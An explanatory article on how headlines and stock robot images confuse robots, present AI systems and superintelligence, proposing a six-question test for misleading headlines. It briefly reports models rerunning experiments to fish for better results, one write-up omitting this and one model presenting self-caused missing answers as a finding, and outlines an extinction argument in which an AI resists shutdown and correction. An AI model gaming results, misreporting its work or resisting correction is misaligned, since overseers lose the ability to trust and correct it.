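# How news headlines represent AI risk and confuse robots, present AI systems and superintelligence

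## Robots, present AI systems and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people use their minds for, from ranking search results to writing software. News reports on the risks of AI often blur three things: robots, which are machines that act on the physical world; the AI systems that companies sell today; and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Their dangers differ, so a reader who takes a warning about superintelligence for a statement about the chatbot on their phone will wrongly conclude either that the warning is absurd or that the chatbot is deadly.

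Some of the confusion comes from the term "AI". Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 people who work in AI. They note that on social media alone, "AI" can mean the software that picks the posts in a feed, an automated account that poses as a person, or AI in some other setting that users are discussing. Researchers often study chatbots and robots, but most contact between people and AI arguably happens in search engines and online shops, where users see no face and have no conversation. Entrepreneurs and journalists also use the term to draw attention to their work, and Anthis and colleagues suspect that it conveys less as a result.

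### The kinds of system

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task. For example, the chess program Stockfish plays better than any human but can do nothing else. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them, so a narrow system can far exceed human ability in its field.

A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as translating a letter, finding the fault in a computer program and explaining a tax form. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. These products are built on large language models, which are programs that acquired their abilities by training on enormous quantities of text. A chatbot is the interface through which most people use these models.

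An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other software. Claude Code, which programmers use to write and run code, is an agent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how an agent can operate an ordinary desktop computer. The model receives a picture of the screen, responds with a click or some typing, and repeats this with a new picture until the job is done or the budget runs out. An agent's mistake can do damage directly, such as by deleting a file, while a chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone believes it.

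A robot is a machine that acts on the physical world, with or without AI. A robotic welding arm that repeats one programmed movement in a car factory uses little or no AI, while a driverless taxi, which is also a robot, uses a great deal.

Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists. The definition excludes the chess program Stockfish, which far surpasses people at only one task, and any model that merely matches a competent professional. Headlines also use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. This standard is lower than superintelligence and much vaguer, because readers must judge for themselves what counts as "well" and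 "wide".

These terms can overlap because they describe different properties. "Robot" refers to having a body, "narrow" and "general-purpose" to the range of tasks a system can do, and "agent" to what a system does with its output. A general-purpose model can run as an agent, and engineers can connect it to a robot.

### Where the AI of late 2026 falls

For most of the history of AI, every working system was narrow, and anything broader was an idea about the future. Reporters could safely describe a real product as narrow and a story about machines that outthink people as speculation. Writers still use these two categories, but the leading systems of late 2026 fit neither.

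General-purpose models can do work in mathematics and physics that no chess program does. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one such model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which differ in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language so exact that a computer can check every step, which is an enormous job for a proof of this size. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s, states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The same model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

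The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance job. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The jobs include floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and 3D models of jewellery. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

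When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newest figures, from the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are 41.3% for that model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the score covers all 240 projects, 41.3% is about 99 of them.

That figure fits neither of the old categories, narrow AI and superintelligence. A narrow system could not match professionals on both floor plans and data analysis, and a superintelligence would not lose to a freelancer on most of the listed tasks.

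The failures are also strange by human standards. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer. Current models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still cannot transcribe a piece of music. In one project, which called for a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was untextured and misshapen. Even a much higher score would not mean that machines had taken over whole professions. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and that most jobs are neither.

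The ability most directly relevant to superintelligence is AI research itself, because a system that could do it unaided might speed up the development of its own successors. Present AI systems are clearly limited in this ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group chose a training technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and two leading models that had not been exposed to the paper describing it. Each model was given 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

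GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training considerably, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5 produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better result by chance. Fable 5's output described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training), while Sol's write-up did not mention them. Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

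This was one technique, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but other work supports the result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay built on two case studies, argues that most tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that these are the tasks on which agents have been making progress. Epoch AI also tried to have AI models do its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met 65% of the criteria that the group applies to its employees, but that every piece of work would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models under test. Only one task, making basic charts, went well enough for Epoch to partly automate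 it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with the November models, and none of the six met the standard.

These limits are not necessarily fixed. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast, and the evaluation group METR came to a similar view in November. Its paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Claims such as "AI cannot do research" and "AI can do a freelancer's job" therefore need a date.

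### The argument for extinction risk

An extinction warning is a claim that AI could kill all or nearly all people. The best-known argument for it, which owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, concerns superintelligence or something close to it. In this argument, people build a system far better than themselves at planning, persuasion and using computers. Because people find it very hard to specify exactly what they want, the system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and gaining resources would help it reach almost any goal, so it tries to do all three. Its makers notice the problem and try to correct the system or shut it down, but they fail because it anticipates their moves. It keeps pursuing its goal in ways that leave people without the means to survive.

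Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument also includes the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A system that could improve its own intelligence would become better at improving it, and might quickly surpass human ability. This explains how superintelligence could arrive suddenly. If it arrived slowly, the rest of the argument would still hold, but people would have more time to notice and respond. The test that Owen and Bye describe is evidence against such an explosion already being under way with the models they examined, but it does not show what a superintelligence would do.

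The argument for AI risk does not require a robot. The system needs some way to affect the world, and with an internet connection it can exploit flaws in other software, move money and persuade people to do things. It can leave physical work to humans who do not know who they are working for, or to machines that already exist.

Nor does the argument require consciousness. A chess program guards its king without feeling anything about the king, and guards it well enough to beat a grandmaster. What matters for the argument is which actions a system selects and how good it is at selecting them. (Whether a word like "wants" is a fair description of such a system is a separate dispute.)

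In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo holds that a system could care about its own survival only if it had a body. The body need not be humanoid, but it must be organised like a living thing, with parts that depend on one another and a whole that falls apart unless it keeps itself going. Today's language models have nothing like this, since no sentence they produce puts their own existence at stake. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, replies in effect that an AI need not care about survival, because any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive to finish what people asked of it. Di Paolo's objection is a serious challenge to the claim that AI has a will to live, but a weaker one to the extinction argument, which requires only that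 AI acts to survive.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a more fundamental objection. She disputes the assumption that a machine would seize resources and prevent interference merely because it is intelligent. A person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee, she tells Quanta Magazine, does not first gather all the resources in the world to make sure that nobody can interfere. If intelligence does not bring that kind of single-mindedness, the third sentence of the argument fails and the conclusion loses most of its support. No one can settle the matter by observation, because no superintelligence exists. Mitchell does not think that the absence of real desires makes AI safe. She says a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

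### Which risks go with which kind

The table lists the risks that people commonly ascribe to each kind of thing. It does not rate how likely they are.

| Kind of thing | Does it exist? | Examples | Risks commonly ascribed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Yes | Factory welding arm, driverless taxi | Injuries and crashes; lost manual jobs; weapons that pick targets without a human decision |
| Present AI systems | Yes | Stockfish (narrow AI), Claude (general-purpose model), Claude Code (AI agent) | Biased decisions; misinformation; loss of privacy; lost office jobs; unhealthy dependence on chatbots; help for people who want to make weapons; agents that damage data or accounts |
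| Superintelligence | No | None | Loss of human control over AI; human extinction |

The middle row also includes serious dangers. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes by which AI might lead to extinction, and only the one through misaligned goals typically assumes AGI or superintelligence. The other is through accidents and misuse, especially by people who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a system designed to find medicines and had it search for poisons instead. It generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. The system was narrow AI, so a journalist who links such a danger to AI in use today is not confusing present systems with superintelligence. However, a list of candidate molecules is still a long way from a weapon, and even further from human extinction.

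The words used for severe risks do not help readers distinguish between robots, present AI systems and superintelligence. People often use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as synonyms, and Swoboda and colleagues find this both among those who warn of extinction and among their critics. Philosophers use "existential risk" more broadly, to also cover a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia, but in the public debate it nearly always means extinction.

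The distinction between robots and present AI systems is becoming less clear. On RoboDojo Sim, a test in which a model controls simulated robots, Anthropic lists scores of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Both are general-purpose models that also answer questions in a chat window. Models that can control simulated robots may soon control real ones, and a photograph of a robot beside a news story about Claude would then sometimes be accurate.

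## When a headline misrepresents its source

A headline has about ten words to report a paper, speech or open letter that may run to thousands, so its writer has to leave out nearly everything. An omission is an error only when it gives readers a belief that the source does not support. Telling acceptable omissions from errors takes a definition of framing and a test for misrepresentation.

### Framing, which no headline can avoid

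Communication researchers still cite Robert Entman's definition of framing, from *Framing* (1993). To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable in a text, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. His example is American foreign news during the Cold War, in which reporters treated certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended US support for the other side.

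Equivalence framing puts the same fact in other words. Entman retells the best-known experiment on it, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans. One version of the question offered a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain programme. The other version offered a programme under which 400 people would die for certain, or a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme in that version, although the options were the same. Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and the gamble also results in 400 deaths on average (2/3 × 600).

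Emphasis framing changes which facts or considerations the reader sees. In surveys that Entman cites, most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Each question raised a consideration that the other left out, rather than wording the same fact differently.

Headlines about AI use both equivalence framing and emphasis framing. An editor reporting Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index could write "AI matches professionals on 41% of test projects" or "AI falls short of professionals on 59% of test projects", which is equivalence framing. Leading with the misshapen bathroom model instead of the score would be emphasis framing. Framing can affect how readers see AI. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues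 in Science Communication* that Germans trusted AI somewhat more after an article that stressed progress than after one that stressed risk.

Even so, framing is not wrong in itself. Zizi Papacharissi's *The Importance of Being a Headline* describes headlines as the first step in turning events into stories, and that step always involves selection. Saying that a headline "frames AI as a threat" therefore doesn't establish that anything is wrong with it. A headline misrepresents its source when someone who reads only the headline would infer something that the source denies or does not support. By this standard, both headlines about the test projects are acceptable, but "AI can do 41% of freelance work" is not, because nobody has shown that the 240 projects are typical of all freelance work.

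### Six questions

A reader can apply the definition by working out how someone who has read only the headline would answer six questions, then comparing those answers with the source. The questions are which system the headline is about, what the system did or might do, under what conditions, when, how probable that is, and who says so.

In an invented paper, university economists estimate that AI agents could take over 30% of insurance clerks' tasks by 2036 if insurers replace their old software. They put the chance of this at one in four. Each headline in the table gets one answer wrong.

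| Question | Invented headline | What the paper supports |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Robots could take over 30% of insurance clerks' tasks | The paper is about AI agents, which are software |
| What did it do, or might it do? | AI agents could replace 30% of insurance clerks | 30% of the tasks, which may cost fewer jobs or none |
| Under what conditions? | AI agents could slot straight into insurers' offices | Insurers would have to replace their software first |
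| When? | AI agents are taking over insurance clerks' tasks | By 2036 |
| How probable? | AI agents will do 30% of clerks' tasks by 2036 | One chance in four |
| Who says so? | Insurers expect AI agents to do clerks' work | University economists |

"Insurance clerks have nothing to fear from AI, say economists" would fail too, since a one-in-four chance is not nothing.

A headline does not have to answer all six questions, and hardly any could. An omission, such as a missing date, does harm only if readers fill it in wrongly. Predicting whether they will takes judgement, because readers differ in what they already believe. Entman makes a similar point about frames, that a reader's existing ideas may prevent an emphasis in the text from having any effect.

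One way to reduce the guesswork is to write down an interpretation based on the headline and picture alone, then compare it with one based on the full article. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a paper on news previews that mislead by omission, does this and also sorts misleading previews by how to fix them. A better headline can fix the preview if the picture only provides background, but the editor has to replace a picture that itself suggests the wrong event, person or date.

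The test measures how accurately a headline reports its source, whether or not the source's claims are true. A headline can therefore pass by accurately reporting a foolish paper, or fail by misreporting a cautious one, even if later events happen to confirm what the headline said.

### True words, false impression

A headline can pass a word-by-word check and still mislead. Md Main Uddin Rony's *When News Headlines Go Wrong* (2025) distinguishes misleading headlines from fake news, which is made up, and from clickbait, which exaggerates to win clicks. A misleading headline may do neither. Its example is "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer". The study behind that headline did link drinking more than 700 millilitres of tea hotter than 60°C to a 90% higher risk. But the article adds that any drink above 65°C probably causes cancer, so switching to equally hot coffee would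 not help.

That is a mild case, and one could defend the headline, because the study was about tea and the word "hot" is there. *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (Konnikova, 2014) gives a worse one. The *Daily Express*, a British newspaper, ran the headline "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer" over an article that called pollution a leading *environmental* cause. Leaving out "environmental" made pollution appear to rank above smoking, which was still the main cause.

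Readers reasonably assume that a headline gives the main point. Suppose burglaries rose by 0.2% last year after falling by 10% over a decade. The headline "Number of burglaries going up" would be accurate, but it would give readers the wrong idea of the overall trend. The psychologist Ullrich Ecker used this headline to test whether reading the article corrects that impression.

### What happens to readers who go on to the article

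In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues had students at the University of Western Australia each read two news articles and two opinion pieces. Only the headlines varied. Half the students saw "Number of burglaries going up" above an article about burglary, and half saw "Downward trend in burglary rate". The students then took a surprise quiz on what the articles said and what could be inferred from them.

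According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students took part in the study, and those who read news articles with misleading headlines scored 46% on average, compared with 58% for the others. The misleading headlines affected their reasoning less than their memory. Konnikova reports that the students predicted burglaries would fall the following year, whichever headline they had seen.

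The opinion pieces showed the opposite pattern. One contrasted a citizen's worries about genetically modified food with a scientist's view that it was safe. The headline did not affect what students remembered of the article, but those who read "GM foods may pose long-term health risks" predicted more harm to public health than the evidence in the article warranted.

In another experiment, 47 students read crime stories that each showed the face of someone involved. When the headline was about the criminal but the photograph showed the victim, the students rated the victim's face more negatively, even though both the caption and the text identified the victim. Ecker and colleagues explain the results in two ways: a headline influences how people interpret everything after it, and people struggle to update a first impression in memory.

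Konnikova concludes that subtle misdirection does more damage than blatant misdirection, because readers notice the blatant kind and correct for it. The experiment doesn't establish this. The blatant headlines were on news articles and the subtle ones on opinion pieces, so the difference may come from the type of article. The samples were also small, and all the participants were students at one university.

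A larger study supports the finding on memory. Carcioppolo and colleagues, in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, randomly assigned 629 American adults to one of three headlines, with or without the article. The exaggerated one, "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", came from *Cosmopolitan*, but the research behind it had found a modest increase in risk. Everyone then answered three factual questions. With an accurate headline, people who also read the article got 0.73 more answers right on average than people who saw only the headline. The gain was 0.67 with a headline phrased as a question, and there was no gain with the exaggerated headline.

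More reassuringly, people in the same experiment who read the article with a clickbait headline could apply its content to a new case about as well as those who read it with the accurate headline. The headlines also had no detectable effect on how much people thought their own wine drinking put them at risk. An exaggerated headline about a danger can evidently worsen readers' memory of the facts without making them feel more at risk. In a second study, with 1,674 people and several news topics, Carcioppolo and colleagues again concluded that correct information in the article is probably not enough to undo the effect of a clickbait headline.

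Newer experiments have mostly tested variations of the problem rather than repeating Ecker's work. In *Framing the News*, Smoak, Barideaux and Christ (2026) mismatched the tone of headlines and articles without changing the facts. Among 143 students, a positive headline led to better comprehension when the article was negative, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The effect disappeared in a second sample of 191 people. Only 37 of the 143 students had rated the headline's tone as the researchers intended, so the manipulation was weak and the study is little evidence against findings on misleading facts.

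*Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes five experiments by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues with Chinese participants. In one, 503 people rated claims such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain", some of which opened with "Shocking!" The opener made people believe the claims less. When they rated the claims again 54 days later, without the opener, their belief had risen. In other experiments belief recovered after only two weeks, and it did so even in people who had read an article on the subject or whom the researchers reminded of the opener. A reader might infer from "build belief" in Petrova's headline that shocking openers end up more persuasive than plain ones, but the experiments she describes show initial doubt wearing off.

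### Why the headline answers for itself

In the experiments, reading the article repaired only part of the damage done by a bad headline, which weakens the defence journalists sometimes make that the article itself is careful. Many people also never read the article. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of cases, users who shared a link had not clicked on it first. This came to about 80 billion unread shares in four years, according to a New Jersey Institute of Technology release, *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*. Users shared politically extreme links unread more often than neutral ones. S. Shyam Sundar told his university, Penn State, that he had assumed people read and thought about what they shared.

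Some of those users may have read the story elsewhere, such as on the newspaper's own site, and the figure covers only Facebook before 2021. The study also did not measure what anyone understood. But someone who shares a link without reading the story has only the headline, the picture and a line or two of summary to go on, as does any friend who scrolls past it.

Another reason to judge a headline separately from its article is that a different person often wrote it. At newspapers, copy editors (called sub-editors in Britain) traditionally write the headlines, and reporters may first see them when the public does. Magazine writers may have more influence. Konnikova discussed six possible titles with her editor, and they chose one together. It is therefore often unfair to blame the reporter for a headline or to excuse the headline because the reporter did good work.

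Journalists and readers disagree about who should prevent the misunderstanding. Rony interviewed 12 journalists, who stressed that audiences need to read critically, and 12 readers, who expected to be able to trust a headline on its own. The evidence favours the readers, because even careful readers retain traces of the error. Accurate headlines also seem less likely to put readers off than editors might fear. In an experiment with 399 people, Rony corrected misleading headlines by adding a note of uncertainty, restoring missing context or removing emotional language. The corrections, especially removing emotional language, made headlines more credible and helped people interpret them accurately, without reducing interest.

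### The open letter of January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that many AI researchers signed. About 70 researchers had just met in Puerto Rico for a three-day conference on AI safety, and the institute had invited no reporters. The signatories of the letter, titled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", wanted research aimed at "maximizing the societal benefit of AI". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) counted only two faintly ominous statements in the letter, one of them a mention of "potential pitfalls".

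CNET, a technology news site, presented the letter in its headline as an attempt by experts to protect humanity from machines. The BBC's headline was about experts reining in AI research.

The BBC's headline attributes to the signatories a position they did not take. They had set out priorities for research, but a reader of the headline would think they wanted less of it. This is a plain error, and the need for brevity does not explain it.

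CNET's headline is harder to judge. Safety research does aim to protect people from the failures of machines, and a document that accompanied the letter had a section on superintelligence. But someone who saw only the headline would probably think that a robot or a superintelligence might attack or destroy humanity, and that this was likely enough, and soon enough, for experts to raise the alarm. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University who contributed to the letter, was thinking of quite different problems, such as a mortgage company's system that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. He told Popular Science that an AI takeover was a possible concern but "not that big of a worry for us".

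Popular Science blamed haste, noting that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. It also accused journalists of lying, but its own explanation undercuts that charge, because someone who skims a document and misreads it isn't deceiving readers on purpose.

Popular Science's own headline also does badly on the test. A reader would infer from "Tricked Into Fearing" that fear of AI rested on a deception, but the article acknowledges that some AI researchers, whom it calls a small minority, were extremely concerned about superintelligence. Soon after publication, the entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged $10 million for the institute to distribute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

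The BBC and CNET headlines still misrepresented their sources, because a headline has to match what its source said at the time. The same applies to predictions. In 2015, Selman doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians. The general-purpose models of 2026 have made that doubt look dated, but a 2015 headline saying he predicted such machines would still have been wrong.

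### Dismissing a risk by misdescribing it

A year later the institute objected to coverage with the opposite fault. In *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, Ariel Conn (2016) replied for the institute to two articles in the online magazine *Slate*. The institute promotes the research these articles criticised, so Conn was defending her own side, and she selected the quotations below.

In "Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve", Michael Chorost discussed Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that wipes out life by covering the Earth with some worthless product. Chorost called this impossible because such a mind "would need time and resources to invent humanity-destroying technologies". That need is consistent with Bostrom's argument. As Conn points out, the worry is that the system would gain both before anyone realised what it was doing. Chorost left out this condition and then treated its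 absence as a refutation, so his article fails on the third of the six questions.

Much of the rest of his article argues about what a superintelligence would do, and a writer can take either side of that argument without misrepresenting anyone. Chorost argues that an AI without feelings cannot want anything and so cannot act against people. Conn answers that a word processor marks spelling mistakes without wanting good spelling. Like the chess program that guards its king, this example shows that software can pursue a goal without feelings, but not that it would resist its makers. Chorost also expects AI to learn morality because humans would punish bad behaviour. Conn replies that it might instead learn to avoid getting caught, and that people cannot punish harm they fail to recognise.

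Her case against Adam Elkus is stronger. In "How to Be Good", Elkus argued that teaching human values to machines will be hard because societies disagree about values. Conn accepts this but disputes his claim that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had considered only the technical side and neglected the question of whose values should count. Elkus relied on one interview, but in a January 2016 talk at CERN, the European physics laboratory, Russell had listed "values differ across individuals and cultures" among the obvious difficulties. Elkus attributed to Russell a position that Russell did not hold, the same kind of error the BBC made about the open letter.

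The misdescription is in the text of the two *Slate* articles, not in their titles. "Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve" is a fair statement of what Chorost recommended, and "How to Be Good" makes no claim about Russell. The six questions apply to the text of an article just as they do to a headline. Two days after Elkus's article appeared, *Slate* published an interview with Russell by another writer, which Conn considered a reasonable account of Russell's work. The interview could correct the misdescription only for people who read both pieces.

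## Robots used to picture AI

A picture can misrepresent a source even when the headline is accurate. News sites often illustrate stories about software with a humanoid robot, which gives readers the wrong answer to the first of the six questions, which system the story is about. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots* collects examples, such as R2-D2 from *Star Wars* beside an article about AI for small businesses, and a toy robot beside a *Harvard Business Review* article on insurance. Some outlets also call software a "robot", as many did with two Facebook chatbots in 2017.

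### How a film robot came to stand for software

The story of a creation that turns on its maker is much older than computers. An essay in The Conversation (2026) links the myth of Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, the 1984 film behind the best-known picture of dangerous AI. The enemy in that film is software called Skynet, a military computer network that decides to exterminate humanity, starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt the survivors. Because a network is hard to show in a picture, the film's posters and news pictures about AI show a robot instead.

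Newsroom routine keeps robot pictures in use. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the design researcher Maggie Mustaklem says most journalists presumably rely on stock photo libraries, which offer little except robots, blue brains and glowing code. Reporters rarely help to choose the final picture, and they often don't write the headline either. Mustaklem recalls similar graphics from MIT's AI labs in the late 1990s and thinks the style developed about a decade earlier, though she has not studied its history closely. The graphics have since become more lifelike, but their subjects have hardly changed.

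Image generators may prolong the habit of picturing AI as robots, because they learned from such pictures. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* warns of a feedback loop. When Mustaklem's interviewer asked ChatGPT for an image of recent developments in AI, she got a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens.

It is less clear how common robot pictures are. *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that most research on AI coverage has analysed text, and that studies of pictures often use small samples. In German quality newspapers, robot pictures became rarer after ChatGPT appeared, and most pictures with AI stories there showed people.

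### What readers may wrongly infer

A picture of a robot above a story about AI risk suggests that the danger is physical, like being hit or shot. Much of the harm that people attribute to present AI systems is not physical, such as when a biased system turns down a loan application.

The picture also suggests that AI needs a body to be dangerous, though in the argument for extinction risk an internet connection is enough. A reader who believes AI needs a body may think that people are safe as long as nobody builds robot soldiers.

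A picture of the Terminator suggests malice, because the Terminator hunts people on purpose. In the extinction argument, the system has a goal its makers did not intend and no grudge against anyone. A reader who thinks the warning is about hatred can dismiss it as science fiction, because software doesn't hate. The same picture can make another reader afraid of the chatbot on their phone.

The evidence that readers draw these inferences is mostly expert opinion. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars, who felt that the dominant stories about AI mislead the public, but the study did not interview the public. *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), a guide for people who choose pictures, cites research in which non-experts tended to equate AI with robotics. That finding is consistent with the concern about pictures,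 but people could also have got the idea from films.

Dihal and Duarte also object that humanoid robots spread "misplaced fears" of AI overthrowing people. Hinton and Mitchell disagree about whether that fear is misplaced, but an editor can reject the Terminator as an illustration without taking a side.

### An experiment with Siri, Skynet and friendly robots

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct experiment on such pictures, a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone first read a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves". The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures.

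One group read a sentence with a "social progress" frame, in which some say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read one with a "Pandora's box" frame, in which some say AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

The pictures showed virtual assistants (an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the Siri logo), two real personal robots that looked somewhat human, or menacing film AIs (the Skynet logo with a Terminator, and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film). The remaining participants saw no picture.

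Participants then said how much they supported or opposed developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 4, reversed the scores for banning, and averaged the three. They report effects only on this average, so the experiment does not show whether a picture changed support for a ban more than support for funding.

The pictures had no detectable effect on their own, but the texts had a small one. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the progress frame and 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box frame, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither average differed reliably from the 2.50 among people who read no frame. People who read both frames averaged 2.55.

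Pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70 on a five-point scale, among people who read about progress and saw the virtual assistants. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read about dangers and saw Skynet and Ultron. Some of this gap may be due to chance, which would typically produce a difference of nearly 0.3 between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. The gap also doesn't show the effect of the picture alone, because the two groups read different texts. The positions of the extremes are more convincing evidence than the size of the gap, because they fell where earlier research suggested they would, on the pairs in which text and picture matched. The interaction between text and picture explained about 1% of the variation in support.

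The study by Bingaman and colleagues is weak evidence that a picture of the Terminator makes an alarming text more alarming, and no evidence that a picture of a robot turns readers against AI by itself. It doesn't show whether these pictures confuse readers, because the researchers asked people whether they supported AI, not what they thought AI was. A reader could believe that AI means robots and still want the government to fund it.

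The results may also not apply to today's readers. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT, and the researchers suggest that people may have known too little about AI to interpret the pictures without help from the text. Readers who now use a chatbot at work might ignore a robot picture because they know the software isn't a robot, or they might find a menacing one more believable because they have seen what the software can do. The participants also all lived in one country, saw the pictures only once and answered immediately.

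Newer experiments have mostly varied the wording of texts about AI, or tested how people respond to robots that look human to different degrees. None seems to have shown readers the same article about a language model with a picture of a robot, a screenshot or no picture, and then asked which system the article was about and how it might cause harm. Such an experiment would directly test the critics' claim.

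### The robot at Volkswagen

A robot picture suits some stories because they are about robots. On June 29, 2015, a 22-year-old contractor was helping to install a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. He died in hospital. According to DW's *Volkswagen* (2015), such robots normally handle car parts inside a closed-off area, and a company spokesman thought human error was a more likely cause than a fault in the robot. Prosecutors were considering whether to charge anyone.

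The AI Incident Database's *Incident 24* lists 27 reports about the death. Sixteen have "robot kills" in the headline, and two have "accident". A coder noted in the database that no AI was linked to the robot, which makes this an odd entry in a collection of AI incidents.

People connected the death to science fiction within hours, partly because of a coincidence. Sarah O'Connor, a *Financial Times* reporter, tweeted the news, and the heroine of *The Terminator* is named Sarah Connor. According to a Business Insider report in the AI Incident Database, people sent her jokes about Skynet, and she reminded them that someone had died. TimesLIVE mentioned the coincidence in its headline, *Robot kills worker in VW plant, tweet goes viral over Terminator connection* (2015). Even a US government article on workplace safety, the CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, discussed the death through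 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

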